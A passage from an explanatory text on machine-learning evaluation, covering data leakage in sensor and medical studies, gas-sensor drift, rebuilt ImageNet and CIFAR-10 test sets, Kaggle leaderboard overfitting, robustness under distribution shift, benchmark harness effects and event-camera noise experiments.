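Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, two reviewers of the paper, gave their views in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Little objected that recordings of one person can resemble each other without depending on each other. In a set of Parkinson's speech recordings, Little found almost no correlation between a person's successive recordings, yet the feature examined had a different distribution in each person. Holding out a whole person removes that part of the pattern from the training data, so the model may do badly for lack of data and the estimated error may be too high. Little also pointed out that splitting by person leaves other shortcuts in place. If all the healthy participants are younger, a model can use age to tell them from the patients, and people may trust the result because the researchers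 followed the approved procedure.

Saeb and colleagues replied that the next patient in a clinic will also be missing from the training data, so a test should use people the model was not trained on. They added that a random split of a small enough group would let a model diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. This answer is convincing for diagnosis, because a model trained on too few kinds of people will make more mistakes on new patients, and doctors need to know that higher error rate. But Little's point about age still holds, and no split of the same participants would solve that problem. Varoquaux took a middle position, arguing that the right split depends on how the model will be used. A model that follows a known patient over time may learn from that patient's past, provided the test uses later recordings.

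Splitting by person can also fail if the records are wrong. *IMU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for wrist motion sensors, audited an earlier benchmark and found one participant listed under two identity numbers, one in the training set and the other in the test set. Every model was most accurate on this participant's test clips, scoring 88% to 100%, compared with 38% to 88% for the other five test participants.

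A related mistake is to compare a model with an alternative that is too weak. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, looked at programs that predict people's mood from their phones. Most people's mood does not change much from day to day. For some measures, guessing each person's own average accounts for over 80% of the variation, but it cannot detect that someone has got worse. Yet about 77% of the studies they reviewed compared their programs only with a single guess for the whole population. When the training and test sets both include days from the same person, a program can beat that single guess by learning who is usually cheerful.

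Studies of this kind still appear. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a 2026 review, describes two in which the researchers pooled all the participants' days and split them at random. The problem extends well beyond sensor data. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines.

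### Gases identified before their release

A metal-oxide gas sensor changes its electrical resistance when exposed to certain gases. Its readings for the same gas also drift over time as the sensor ages, collects contamination or responds to heat and humidity. In 2013 Vergara and colleagues released 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made over 16 months with 72 such sensors in a wind tunnel, and the dataset became a standard benchmark for artificial smell.

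Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, read the recording times from the names of the data files. The experimenters had recorded each gas in batches, often weeks apart from the next gas, and had never alternated gases from one trial to the next, although the original description could suggest that the order was random. Because the sensors drift, their readings show roughly when a recording was made, and that date indicates which gas was recorded.

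To test this, Dennler and colleagues split each 260-second trial into slices of a tenth of a second. They trained a separate linear classifier on each slice, using a random 80% of the trials, and tested it on the rest. The gas enters the tunnel 20 seconds into each trial, yet the classifier for the first slice named the gas correctly in 94.3% of trials, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

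The usual remedy for drift is to subtract the sensor's starting value from the rest of the trial. This necessarily reduced accuracy on the first slice to chance, but accuracy was already clearly above chance at five seconds. The sensors also drift slightly within each trial, and the pattern of that drift changed over the months too.

To estimate a realistic score, they chose three gases that the experimenters had recorded close together in time. They left out the sensor that drifted most and used a sensor board that drifted less. Without subtraction, accuracy was about 75% before the gas arrived and hardly changed afterwards, so the gas had almost no effect on the result. With subtraction, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33% until the release, as it should, and then climbed slowly to just over 60%. The same kind of classifier had reached 100% on the full dataset, with ten gases to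 choose from. Weaker exposure may account for part of the difference, because the chosen board stood slightly to one side of the gas plume.

At least 17 publications had used the dataset to evaluate gas classifiers, including Imam and Cleland's 2020 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on a brain-inspired circuit for learning smells. Dennler and colleagues called the 17 "potentially affected" and asked their authors to re-evaluate the results. Studies that used the recordings to estimate the distance to a gas source are not affected, because they rely on how turbulence makes the concentration fluctuate and do not try to identify the gas.

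A different split would not fix this benchmark, though it does fix the problem of overlapping windows. When each gas is recorded in its own period, the date identifies the gas however the trials are divided. To prevent this, the experimenters would have had to mix the order of the gases, or at least return to each gas several times. Vergara and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the raw readings and recording times, which few groups in the field do and which made it possible to find the problem.

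The audit shows that sensor drift could explain a high score on this dataset. It does not show whether any of the 17 methods relied on drift, because Dennler and colleagues did not rerun them, and a method that used readings from late in the trial may have learned something real about the gases. The 60% figure also does not predict how well a gas detector would work in a factory, with other gases in the air and sensors that have aged for another year. The MILAN figure has the same limitation because it comes from the same home and sensors as the training data.

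Measuring performance under later conditions requires new recordings, however carefully the original ones are split. Platte and colleagues returned to one of their mines 34 months after the first campaign with a phone released after they trained the models, carried by someone who had contributed no training data. They could reach only 42 of the original 95 location classes. The unchanged models scored at least 0.39 in 95% of 299 repeated trainings, while guessing would score about 0.02.

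## New test sets built to the old recipe

Researchers who suspect that years of tuning have inflated a benchmark's scores can build a second test set using the original procedure and run the published models on it without retraining. If the models work well only on the old examples, they should score lower on the new ones. The most heavily tuned models should also lose the most, which could change the ranking.

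### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

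For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, the large collection that the original pictures came from. They matched the original mix of keywords within each class, and two graduate students labelled the pictures. For ImageNet, they gathered candidates from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with upload dates close to those of the original images. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker looked at a grid of 48 images and picked those that showed a given class, such as goldfish. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original ImageNet images, so the researchers could choose ten new images per class whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

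Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best network tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
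| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Chance cannot explain drops this large, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one point. That leaves adaptive overfitting to the old test set and distribution shift between the old images and the new ones. A single model's drop can't tell these apart, but a whole series of models can. Later models are the product of more tuning on the same test images, so under heavy overfitting their gains should shrink or vanish on new images. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line through the scores and found the reverse:

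- CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7
- ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

Each point gained on the original ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The order of the models hardly changed. The best ImageNet network on the old test came third on the new one, and the network that had been fourth came first.

A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a harder test can produce one without any help from overfitting. Recht and colleagues described a simple model of how this could happen. Every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and both combine through the bell curve. The scores then obey

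Φ⁻¹(new score) = u × Φ⁻¹(old score) + v,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% about 2). If the new images are harder on average but no more varied, u equals 1 and every classifier moves down by the same amount. By a rough calculation, a step of 0.45 on this scale turns the three old CIFAR-10 scores in the table into 95.5%, 85.6% and 73.0%, all within half a point of what the researchers measured. A step of 0.34 does the same for the ImageNet scores to within about a point. The best models lost fewer points on CIFAR-10 because they had few errors to multiply. But the heavily tuned models did not fall noticeably further than one harder test would push them, so the conclusion about overfitting holds.

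Recht and colleagues acknowledged that if reuse of the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, neither the slope nor the models' ranking would show it.

### Why the new ImageNet images were harder

The ImageNet team at first had no good explanation for an 11-point drop on images chosen to match the originals, but they found that accuracy depended heavily on which images were selected. They made two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates. One contained only images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and the average score on it was 3 points below that on the original test set. The other contained the ten most-picked images in each class, and the average score was 2 points above the original. All three new sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them, about as much as it varied among all the networks published after AlexNet.

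A small error in measuring selection frequency could therefore cause a large drop. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found such an error. About ten workers had judged each image, which gives only a rough estimate of its selection frequency. The paper compares the problem to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip each coin ten times and keep the fair ones that land heads every time, the kept coins will have the same record as the rigged ones. But they will land heads only half the time from then on.

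Most Flickr candidates were poorer examples of their class than ImageNet images, because the makers of ImageNet had already filtered theirs. A candidate that seven workers in ten picked was therefore more likely to have had a lucky draw than an ImageNet image with the same result. Engstrom and colleagues worked out a simplified case in which the selection frequencies follow a standard family of curves. With n workers per image, a share

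n / (n + α + β)

of the chosen images has the intended distribution, and the rest resemble unfiltered candidates. The numbers α and β set the shape of the candidates' curve. With both equal to 2, as in their illustration, ten workers get 71% of the set right and forty workers get 91%.

They then had 40 new workers judge each image. In the first study, the new images had looked slightly clearer than the originals, with an average selection frequency of 73% against 71%. In the second, they looked less clear, at 80.7% against 85.2%. Workers in the second study were paid more and had been screened, which could explain why both figures rose, but hardly why the order switched. The bias was also present in the first study's raw data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five workers per image, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

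Reweighting the new images by the better measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from forty workers still contain some noise, and a statistical model of that noise reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The corrected slope was 1.01, give or take 0.09, so a point gained on the old test was worth about a point on the new one. Adaptive overfitting, ordinary differences between the images or further bias may account for some of the remaining 3.6 points. For instance, the original images had passed two rounds of human judgement, years apart, and the new ones only one. This correction does not affect the CIFAR-10 drops, because the researchers did not match selection frequencies for that dataset.

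The correction makes the rebuilt test set less alarming, but it also shows how much ImageNet scores depend on the choice of clear pictures. Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, reached a similar view with a different method. They recreated ImageNet from a huge web collection by searching only the captions, without filtering on the images, and ImageNet models did much worse on the result. They attribute this to people favouring stereotyped, overly simple examples of a class when they filter by looking at pictures, whereas captions carry too little information to select for such examples. Discarding the pictures that workers hesitated over had something of the same effect as fixing the light and background in a laboratory, which ImageNet's makers did not do.

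### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner test of overfitting. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for both without knowing which part each example belongs to. They see their public score during the competition, but the private score, which decides the winner, is hidden until the end. Because both parts come from the same pool, any gap between the scores is due to chance or adaptive overfitting, not distribution shift. This comparison would also reveal a uniform inflation of all scores, which the rebuilt test sets could not rule out.

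Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 that ranked entrants by accuracy. In all but five of these, the average gap was within about 2 points of zero, with the public score sometimes higher and sometimes lower. They found some signs of overfitting among the top tenth of submissions, which should be the most fitted to the public part. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, for example, this group's public scores were about one point too high. They also found more large gaps than chance would produce with a stricter statistical test, but with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

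The five outliers are more relevant to sensor data than the rest. In the worst, a contest on recognising floor surfaces with robots, the organisers had not split the data at random. The other four had test sets that were very small in some respect. The public part of one had 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting. The DVS128 gesture benchmark has far fewer, with about 280 test clips of six people.

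Entrants can still exploit the public score if they set out to. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one. Its public results also had a sharp peak that was missing from its private results, which suggests the fall wasn't only luck, although luck can move a team seven places when scores are close. Such cases seem to be unusual. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the site, finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variation.

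So tuning on the test set probably adds less than a point to most scores when the test set is large. For ImageNet, it adds at most roughly the unexplained 3.6 points, and may well add almost nothing. Such tuning is somewhat harder on Kaggle, which keeps its test labels secret, than on the many research benchmarks that publish theirs. Even so, nothing in these studies comes near the 26 points the gesture network lost when the people, camera and light changed.

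### Does the order of models survive?

People often use a benchmark only to choose between models. A score that is 12 points too high has little effect on that choice if the other scores are too high by a similar amount.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how far this holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and scored them on both ordinary test data and data from changed conditions. When they plotted one score against the other on the Φ⁻¹ scale, the points often fell along a line. Changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of training data usually moved its point along the same line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for.

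| Training data | Changed conditions | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after training on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise at every pixel | 0.44 |

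This regularity is much tighter than we would expect from Ben-David's loose bound. Miller and colleagues proved that a line appears in a simple setting with two classes and bell-curve noise, provided the shift moves the data in a direction unrelated to anything the models have learned. With many features, such a shift affects all models alike. The noise must also keep its overall pattern, growing or shrinking equally in all directions.

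Random pixel noise breaks this second condition. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together, but the added noise is independent from one pixel to the next. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same correlations as the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This exception matters for sensors because an event camera's false events also arise largely pixel by pixel. The exception may be partly due to the small size of the CIFAR-10 pictures, since the trends were straighter when the researchers applied the same corruptions to ImageNet.

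The worst exception came from medicine, where models had to spot tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that had contributed no training data and used its own staining and imaging methods. Among models that scored 95% on slides from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. A buyer would learn almost nothing from the benchmark scores about which model to use in the new hospital. Rankings also changed when Kim and colleagues altered the recording conditions of N-ImageNet.

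Where a line does exist, it helps to show whether a method for making models more robust has really worked. A better model will usually do better under new conditions anyway, simply by moving up the line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as

new score − new score predicted from the old score.

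The ImageNet line above predicts about 66.4% on the rebuilt test for a standard model that scores 78% on the original. Suppose a special training method leaves the original score at 78% but raises the new one to 70%. Its effective robustness is 3.6 points. Another method might score 60% on the original test and 50% on the new one. The line predicts 46.4% for a 60% model, so this method's effective robustness is also 3.6 points, even though it scores 16 points lower than the standard model on the new test. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, which is the change a method makes to the new score. Few of the 204 models they studied had gains on both measures, and none had large gains on both.

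Rankings become less informative near the top of a benchmark, even when the test images stay the same. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports new labels for ImageNet's test images. For the lower-scoring half of the models, scores on the original labels closely tracked scores on the corrected ones. The relationship weakened among the better models, and several of them agreed with the corrected labels more often than the original labels did.

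### Retraining on a deliberately different dataset

The studies so far tested models trained on the benchmark's own training data. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether the designs of those models would keep the same ranking on unrelated data. They built a dataset the size of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but made almost everything else different. They avoided ImageNet's classes and chose web images by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the labels. A network could tell which dataset an image came from 97% of the time.

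The researchers trained nine well-known network designs from scratch on the new data, gave each the same tuning budget, and fixed the rules in advance so that they could not keep adjusting until the expected order appeared. The scores ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and each design's improvement over AlexNet was nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.99.

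*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what conclusions benchmark scores can support, likewise interprets the ImageNet evidence as showing large drops with stable rankings. But the nine designs tested in ImageNot were milestones from about a decade of research, so many of the differences between them were large. The strongest ones scored so close together that their order could easily vary between training runs, as Salaudeen and Hardt found when they trained on CIFAR-10. ImageNot also tests each network on the same kind of images it was trained on. It is therefore good evidence that a design that wins on one large dataset will win on another after retraining, but much weaker evidence about how a finished model will perform without retraining in new conditions, such as a darker room.

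### When a higher score predicts a worse result

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions under which the order reverses. By noisy data they mean training examples with wrong labels, not sensor noise. In one experiment, they trained more than 400 networks on satellite images, corrupting labels with a probability of one half. The region of the world shown in an image partly gave away its label, but this shortcut did not carry over to the new test. Among the networks that had memorised every training label, those with higher scores on the usual kind of data did worse on the new data. With clean labels, networks that scored higher on the usual data also scored higher on the new data. The same was true, though more weakly, when training stopped before the networks had memorised the errors.

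The mechanism is easiest to see in a classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The relevant features cannot explain a wrong label, so the classifier has to put small weights on irrelevant features to fit it. Suppose an example has a total of +1, where anything above zero means "yes", and new conditions shift each irrelevant feature by one unit in the harmful direction. If ten of these features have a weight of 0.02, the total falls to 0.8 and the answer stays right, but if a hundred do, it falls to −1 and the answer becomes wrong. When some labels are wrong, more training data makes this worse because the classifier has more errors to memorise. In a simulation with 300 features, only one of them relevant, larger datasets raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it after the shift.

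It is extreme for half the labels to be wrong, and the reversal requires shortcuts or irrelevant features as well as memorisation. But wearable-sensor data can have some of these problems. For example, a window that begins with walking and ends with sitting gets a single label, which is wrong for part of it. ImageNot also has many wrong labels, yet it preserved the order of the designs. The two results are compatible because Salaudeen and Hardt tested under the training conditions and stopped training early, whereas the reversal appears under a shift and after memorisation.

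Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the ImageNot study and published a book on benchmarks in 2026, argues that a benchmark's main purpose is to rank models and that its absolute scores matter less. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* explains that Hardt's group is puzzled by why rankings should be reliable at all when researchers reuse the same tests so heavily. Focusing on rankings makes sense for someone choosing a network design to develop further, but it is less useful to a hospital, which needs to know how many tumours a model will miss. The tissue-slide evidence suggests that even the ranking may fail there.

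### One model, two test set-ups

Rankings also depend on testing every model in the same way. For large language models, the test includes a harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory between requests and the text it receives. Developers can tune this software without changing the model.

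ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports two scores for that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's own reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and that run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000.

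Changing the harness added about 37 points with the model unchanged. The higher score is a fair measure of the model together with its adapter. A customer who uses both may well get that performance, but one who connects the model to other software can't count on it. Comparing one company's adapted score with another's standard score is also not a valid way to rank their models.

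## Controlled experiments: adding noise, motion and darkness one at a time

The gesture network lost 26 points when the people, camera, speed and light all changed together, so the result can't show how much each change contributed to the loss. In a controlled experiment, researchers keep the trained model and the objects the same and change only one recording condition. This can show what a model is sensitive to, though it may not predict how well the model will do outside the laboratory.

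### Nine re-recordings of N-ImageNet

Kim and colleagues built N-ImageNet partly for this purpose. They mounted the camera on two motor-driven toothed racks at right angles, controlled by a programmable circuit board, so they could repeat a path or change its shape, length or speed while the monitor showed the same pictures. They recorded the dataset's validation pictures (the ones used for scoring) nine more times, five with a different camera path and four with a different monitor brightness. Classifiers trained on the original recordings then had to recognise the same pictures from different events.

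*Ev-TTA* (Kim, Hwang and Kim, 2022) reports the accuracy on each of the nine sets, averaged over six classifiers that receive the events in different formats.

| Set | Camera path or light at the camera | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Square, 3 mm across the diagonal, 5 cycles a second; 70 lux | 46.8% |
| 1 | Up and down, 4.5 mm, 8.3 cycles a second | 43.3% |
| 2 | Side to side, 3 mm | 33.8% |
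| 3 | Up and down, 6 mm | 39.6% |
| 4 | Side to side, 6 mm | 24.8% |
| 5 | Square, 6 mm across the diagonal | 36.2% |
| 6 | 12.75 lux, contrast also changed | 21.5% |
| 7 | 23.4 lux | 30.3% |
| 8 | 95.5 lux | 36.6% |
| 9 | 111 lux, contrast also changed | 34.9% |

The direction of movement mattered more than its speed. Sets 3 and 4 differ only in direction, and accuracy was 15 points lower when the camera moved from side to side. Set 2 had the slowest movement of the five and lowered accuracy by 13 points, while the much faster up-and-down movement of set 1 lowered it by 3. An edge parallel to the camera's movement produces few events, so any straight path leaves some edges faint, but that doesn't explain why sideways movement was so much worse.

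Kim and colleagues grouped sets 1 and 2 as small path changes and sets 3, 4 and 5 as large ones, and reported that accuracy fell further as the change grew. This is true of the group averages but not of the individual sets, since set 2 did worse than sets 3 and 5.

The brightness results are also odd. An ideal pixel responds only to brightness ratios, so sets 7 and 8 should have produced the same events as the original, provided the monitor's brightness setting scales every part of the picture equally. Yet the score fell 10 points with about a third more light and 16 points with a third of the original light. The cause must be something the ideal model leaves out, such as noise, slow pixels or flicker in the monitor's backlight. Sets 6 and 9 are harder to interpret because the researchers also changed the monitor's gamma setting, which alters the contrast between light and dark areas.

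Testing one change at a time doesn't show what several would do together. Accuracy fell by 22 points on set 4 and 25 on set 6, but the two losses can't simply be added, because the total would put accuracy below zero. None of the nine sets combines a new path with a new light level.

### Eleven ways to present events to a network

An ordinary image network can't take a list of events as input, so a program first packs the events into an image-like grid called an event representation. Kim and colleagues compared eleven of these using the same network design. Some store only where events occurred, or how many, and others store the time of the latest event at each pixel. Two of them, Event Spike Tensor (EST) and MatrixLSTM, learn from the training data how to pack the events. The table shows seven of the eleven, and "large brightness changes" means the average of sets 6 and 9.

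| Representation | What it stores for each pixel | Original | Large path changes | Large brightness changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EST | Learned values | 48.9% | 32.4% | 22.4% |
| DiST | Latest time, discounted and ranked | 48.4% | 35.9% | 30.9% |
| Sorted time surface | Latest time, ranked | 47.9% | 33.7% | 28.4% |
| Event histogram | Number of events | 47.7% | 32.5% | 27.7% |
| DiT | Latest time, discounted | 46.1% | 33.6% | 28.4% |
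| Timestamp image | Latest time | 45.9% | 33.7% | 28.0% |
| MatrixLSTM | Learned values | 32.2% | 25.6% | 23.6% |

EST ranked first of the eleven representations on the original recordings and last under large brightness changes. It may have fitted its training conditions too closely, because a learned representation can adapt to anything regular in its training data, including a single light level. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the two learned representations started from networks pretrained on photographs and the other nine started from scratch. MatrixLSTM was the only exception to the general decline, with its accuracy rising slightly from 32.2% to 33.0% under small path changes.

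Kim and colleagues' own design, DiST (Discounted Sorted Timestamp Image), starts from the time of the latest event at each pixel and is meant to correct two faults.

The first fault is noise. A false event can be the latest at its pixel and so look like fresh information. DiST therefore moves each time back by an amount proportional to

D = (newest time − oldest time) / number of events,

calculated over events of the same polarity in a small neighbourhood of the pixel. Suppose a passing edge triggers ten events nearby within 20 milliseconds. Then D is 2 milliseconds. Two false events 40 milliseconds apart give a D of 20 milliseconds, so DiST treats them as much older than they are. The formula misses the extreme case, however. A single event with no others nearby is both the newest and the oldest, so its discount is zero.

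The second fault is that raw times depend on speed. If an edge crosses three pixels at 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds, an edge moving twice as fast crosses them at 5, 10 and 15. A network trained at the slower speed receives different numbers for the same shape at the faster one. DiST sorts all the discounted times and stores each pixel's rank, scaled between 0 and 1, so the three pixels are ranked first, second and third at either speed.

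DiST scored highest under every kind of change. It beat the sorted time surface by only half a point on the original recordings but by at least 2 points on the altered ones, so it has some effective robustness beyond its better starting score. There is less support for the explanation that sorting helps by removing the effect of speed. DiT is DiST without sorting, and adding sorting raised accuracy by 2.3 points on the original recordings, 2.2 under large path changes and 2.5 under large brightness changes. If sorting worked mainly by removing the effect of speed, it should have helped most when the path changed. The event histogram contains no times, yet it lost 15 points under large path changes, compared with 12 for the timestamp image, so most of the damage must come from changes in where events occur and how many there are.

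### Recovering accuracy without labels

A drop in accuracy can mean that the altered recordings no longer contain enough information to identify the object, or that they do but the model fails to use it. The *Ev-TTA* experiments help distinguish these cases. Ev-TTA adjusts a trained classifier to new recordings without using their labels. It cuts each recording into several short slices, all showing the same object, and adjusts the network so that its predictions for the slices agree. When the predictions already agree, it also makes them more confident. It changes only the layers that rescale signals inside the network, because retraining every layer made the classes collapse into one another.

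With this adjustment, average accuracy on the nine sets rose from 33.4% to 44.0%. On the five sets with a new camera path, it was between 44.5% and 48.0%, about the same as the unadjusted classifiers scored on the original recordings. The recordings with new paths therefore still contained the information, but the classifiers had learned to find it only in events from one path. These figures are somewhat high because the program went through the test recordings once to adjust and again to be scored. When it did both in a single pass, the average was 41.1%.

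The two dim sets improved too, but only to 29.5% and 38.4%. Much of their noise had a single polarity, so Kim, Hwang and Kim added a step that deletes events with no neighbours of the opposite polarity whenever one polarity is unusually common. In a test with one representation, this step added about 2 points. The results stayed low either because dim light had destroyed some of the information or because the method couldn't recover it.

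*EventCLIP* (2023), which adapts a model trained on pictures and captions to event data, used the same nine sets to test robustness. Two later studies, one on false events and one on event rates, instead altered existing recordings in software. This takes far less work and allows many more levels of each change, but it doesn't capture how the camera itself would respond to the new conditions.

### Adding false events

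Kowalczyk and colleagues added artificial noise to three datasets: N-Caltech101, a 100-class version of N-ImageNet, and N-Cars, a set of real street recordings with and without cars. Their program divides time into tiny steps, gives each step a small chance of producing a false event, and places any such event at a random pixel. This closely approximates a Poisson process with the same rate at every pixel. They tested convolutional, transformer, spiking and graph-based networks at rates from 0.01 to 5 false events per pixel per second.

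They also varied the training data. The table shows the convolutional network's accuracy on N-Caltech101 after training on the original recordings, recordings cleaned by a noise filter, or recordings with one fixed level of added noise.

| False events per pixel per second in the test | Trained on originals | Trained on cleaned recordings | Trained with 1 false event per pixel per second |
|---|---|---|---|
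| 0.01 | 67.2% | 68.8% | 66.8% |
| 0.05 | 67.3% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| 0.1 | 64.8% | 53.7% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 54.1% | 50.2% | 69.9% |
| 2 | 46.8% | 48.8% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 35.4% | 38.0% | 45.2% |

The second column shows a risk of cleaning a dataset before publishing it. At 0.05 false events per pixel per second, a 50-millisecond window from this sensor contains about 108 false events, compared with about 19,000 recorded ones. That was enough to lower the score of the network trained on cleaned data by 12 points. The network trained on the untouched recordings, which contain some noise of their own, lost nothing. A test on cleaned recordings would have ranked the two networks in the wrong order for almost any real camera.

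Training at one fixed noise level worked near that level but failed beyond it. Accuracy was 69.4% at 1.5 false events per pixel per second but fell to 52.8% at 2.5. Kowalczyk and colleagues propose noise injection, which draws a new noise level at random, sometimes zero, for each training recording. With this method, the convolutional network scored 69.5% at the lowest test level and 69.4% at the highest.

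Sensitivity to noise depended on the task as well as the network. When trained on the original recordings, the transformer lost only 8 points on N-Caltech101 between the lowest and highest noise levels, but the same design fell from 89.5% to 52.7% on N-Cars, little better than chance. The graph network was the least stable. Its accuracy on N-Caltech101 dropped from 55.3% to 16.0%, and even noise injection did not stabilise it. Kowalczyk and colleagues suggest this is because each event in the graph connects to only a few neighbours, and false events take some of those places.

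With no noise added to the test, noise injection lowered performance by at most 1 point on average compared with training on cleaned recordings. The spiking network did up to 2 points worse with noise injection on the 100-class set, but 2 points better on N-Caltech101.

### Filtering the noise out

The usual remedy is to filter the events before they reach the network. The simplest of the three filters in the study deletes any event that has no other event in the surrounding three-by-three block of pixels within 10 milliseconds. It works well while noise is sparse, because false events seldom occur next to each other. At higher rates they do so by accident. With a false-event rate of λ per pixel per second and eight neighbouring pixels, the chance that a false event passes the filter is roughly

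1 − exp(−8 × 0.01 × λ).

At one false event per pixel per second, about 8% of false events pass the filter, or some 170 of the 2,160 in a window. An unfiltered window contains about the same number at a rate of 0.08. The network trained on cleaned data scored 57.1% and 53.7% at unfiltered rates of 0.05 and 0.1. With the filter, at a rate of 1, it scored 54.7%, which is between those two scores and so fits this rough calculation.

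A filter can also reduce accuracy more than the noise does. EDnCNN, a neural-network filter, removed far more events than the other two filters. On the 100-class set, the convolutional network trained on original recordings scored 42.9% without a filter at the lowest noise level and 14.2% with EDnCNN, and it scored lower with EDnCNN at every noise level tested. The researchers used the settings supplied by EDnCNN's developers, so retuning might have helped, but someone installing a camera may well use those settings too.

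The other two filters raised the average accuracy of every network that had trained only on cleaned data. When the networks had trained with injected noise, these filters lowered the averages of the convolutional, transformer and spiking networks by at most about 5 points, and helped the graph network only on N-Caltech101 and N-Cars. EDnCNN again reduced accuracy the most, more than halving every network's average on the 100-class set. Filters also reduce the amount of data a device has to store and process.

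The tests so far used the same kind of artificial noise as the training data. To test the networks on real noise, Kowalczyk and colleagues recorded a still scene under constant light with an event camera, varied the camera's threshold to get different amounts of noise, and added the resulting false events to N-Caltech101. Noise injection again gave the most stable results for the convolutional, transformer and spiking networks. For the graph network, training at a fixed noise level of 1 was better when the real noise was close to that level.

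This is good evidence that the artificial noise resembles real noise, but the test was not done in the dark. The researchers added the false events to recordings made in good light, where the object's own events remained complete and on time. In dim light, an edge also triggers fewer events, and they arrive late. The N-ImageNet recordings at 12.75 lux include all of these effects.

### The complaint that datasets are too loosely controlled

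In *A Systematic Parametric Campaign to Benchmark Event Cameras in Computer Vision Tasks*, Cazzato, Renaldi and Bono (2025), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argue that event-camera benchmarks have too little control rather than too much. Most of the datasets come from loosely controlled scenes, each recorded with a single camera configuration. If a program fails on such a recording, nobody can tell whether the light, the speed or the threshold caused the failure.

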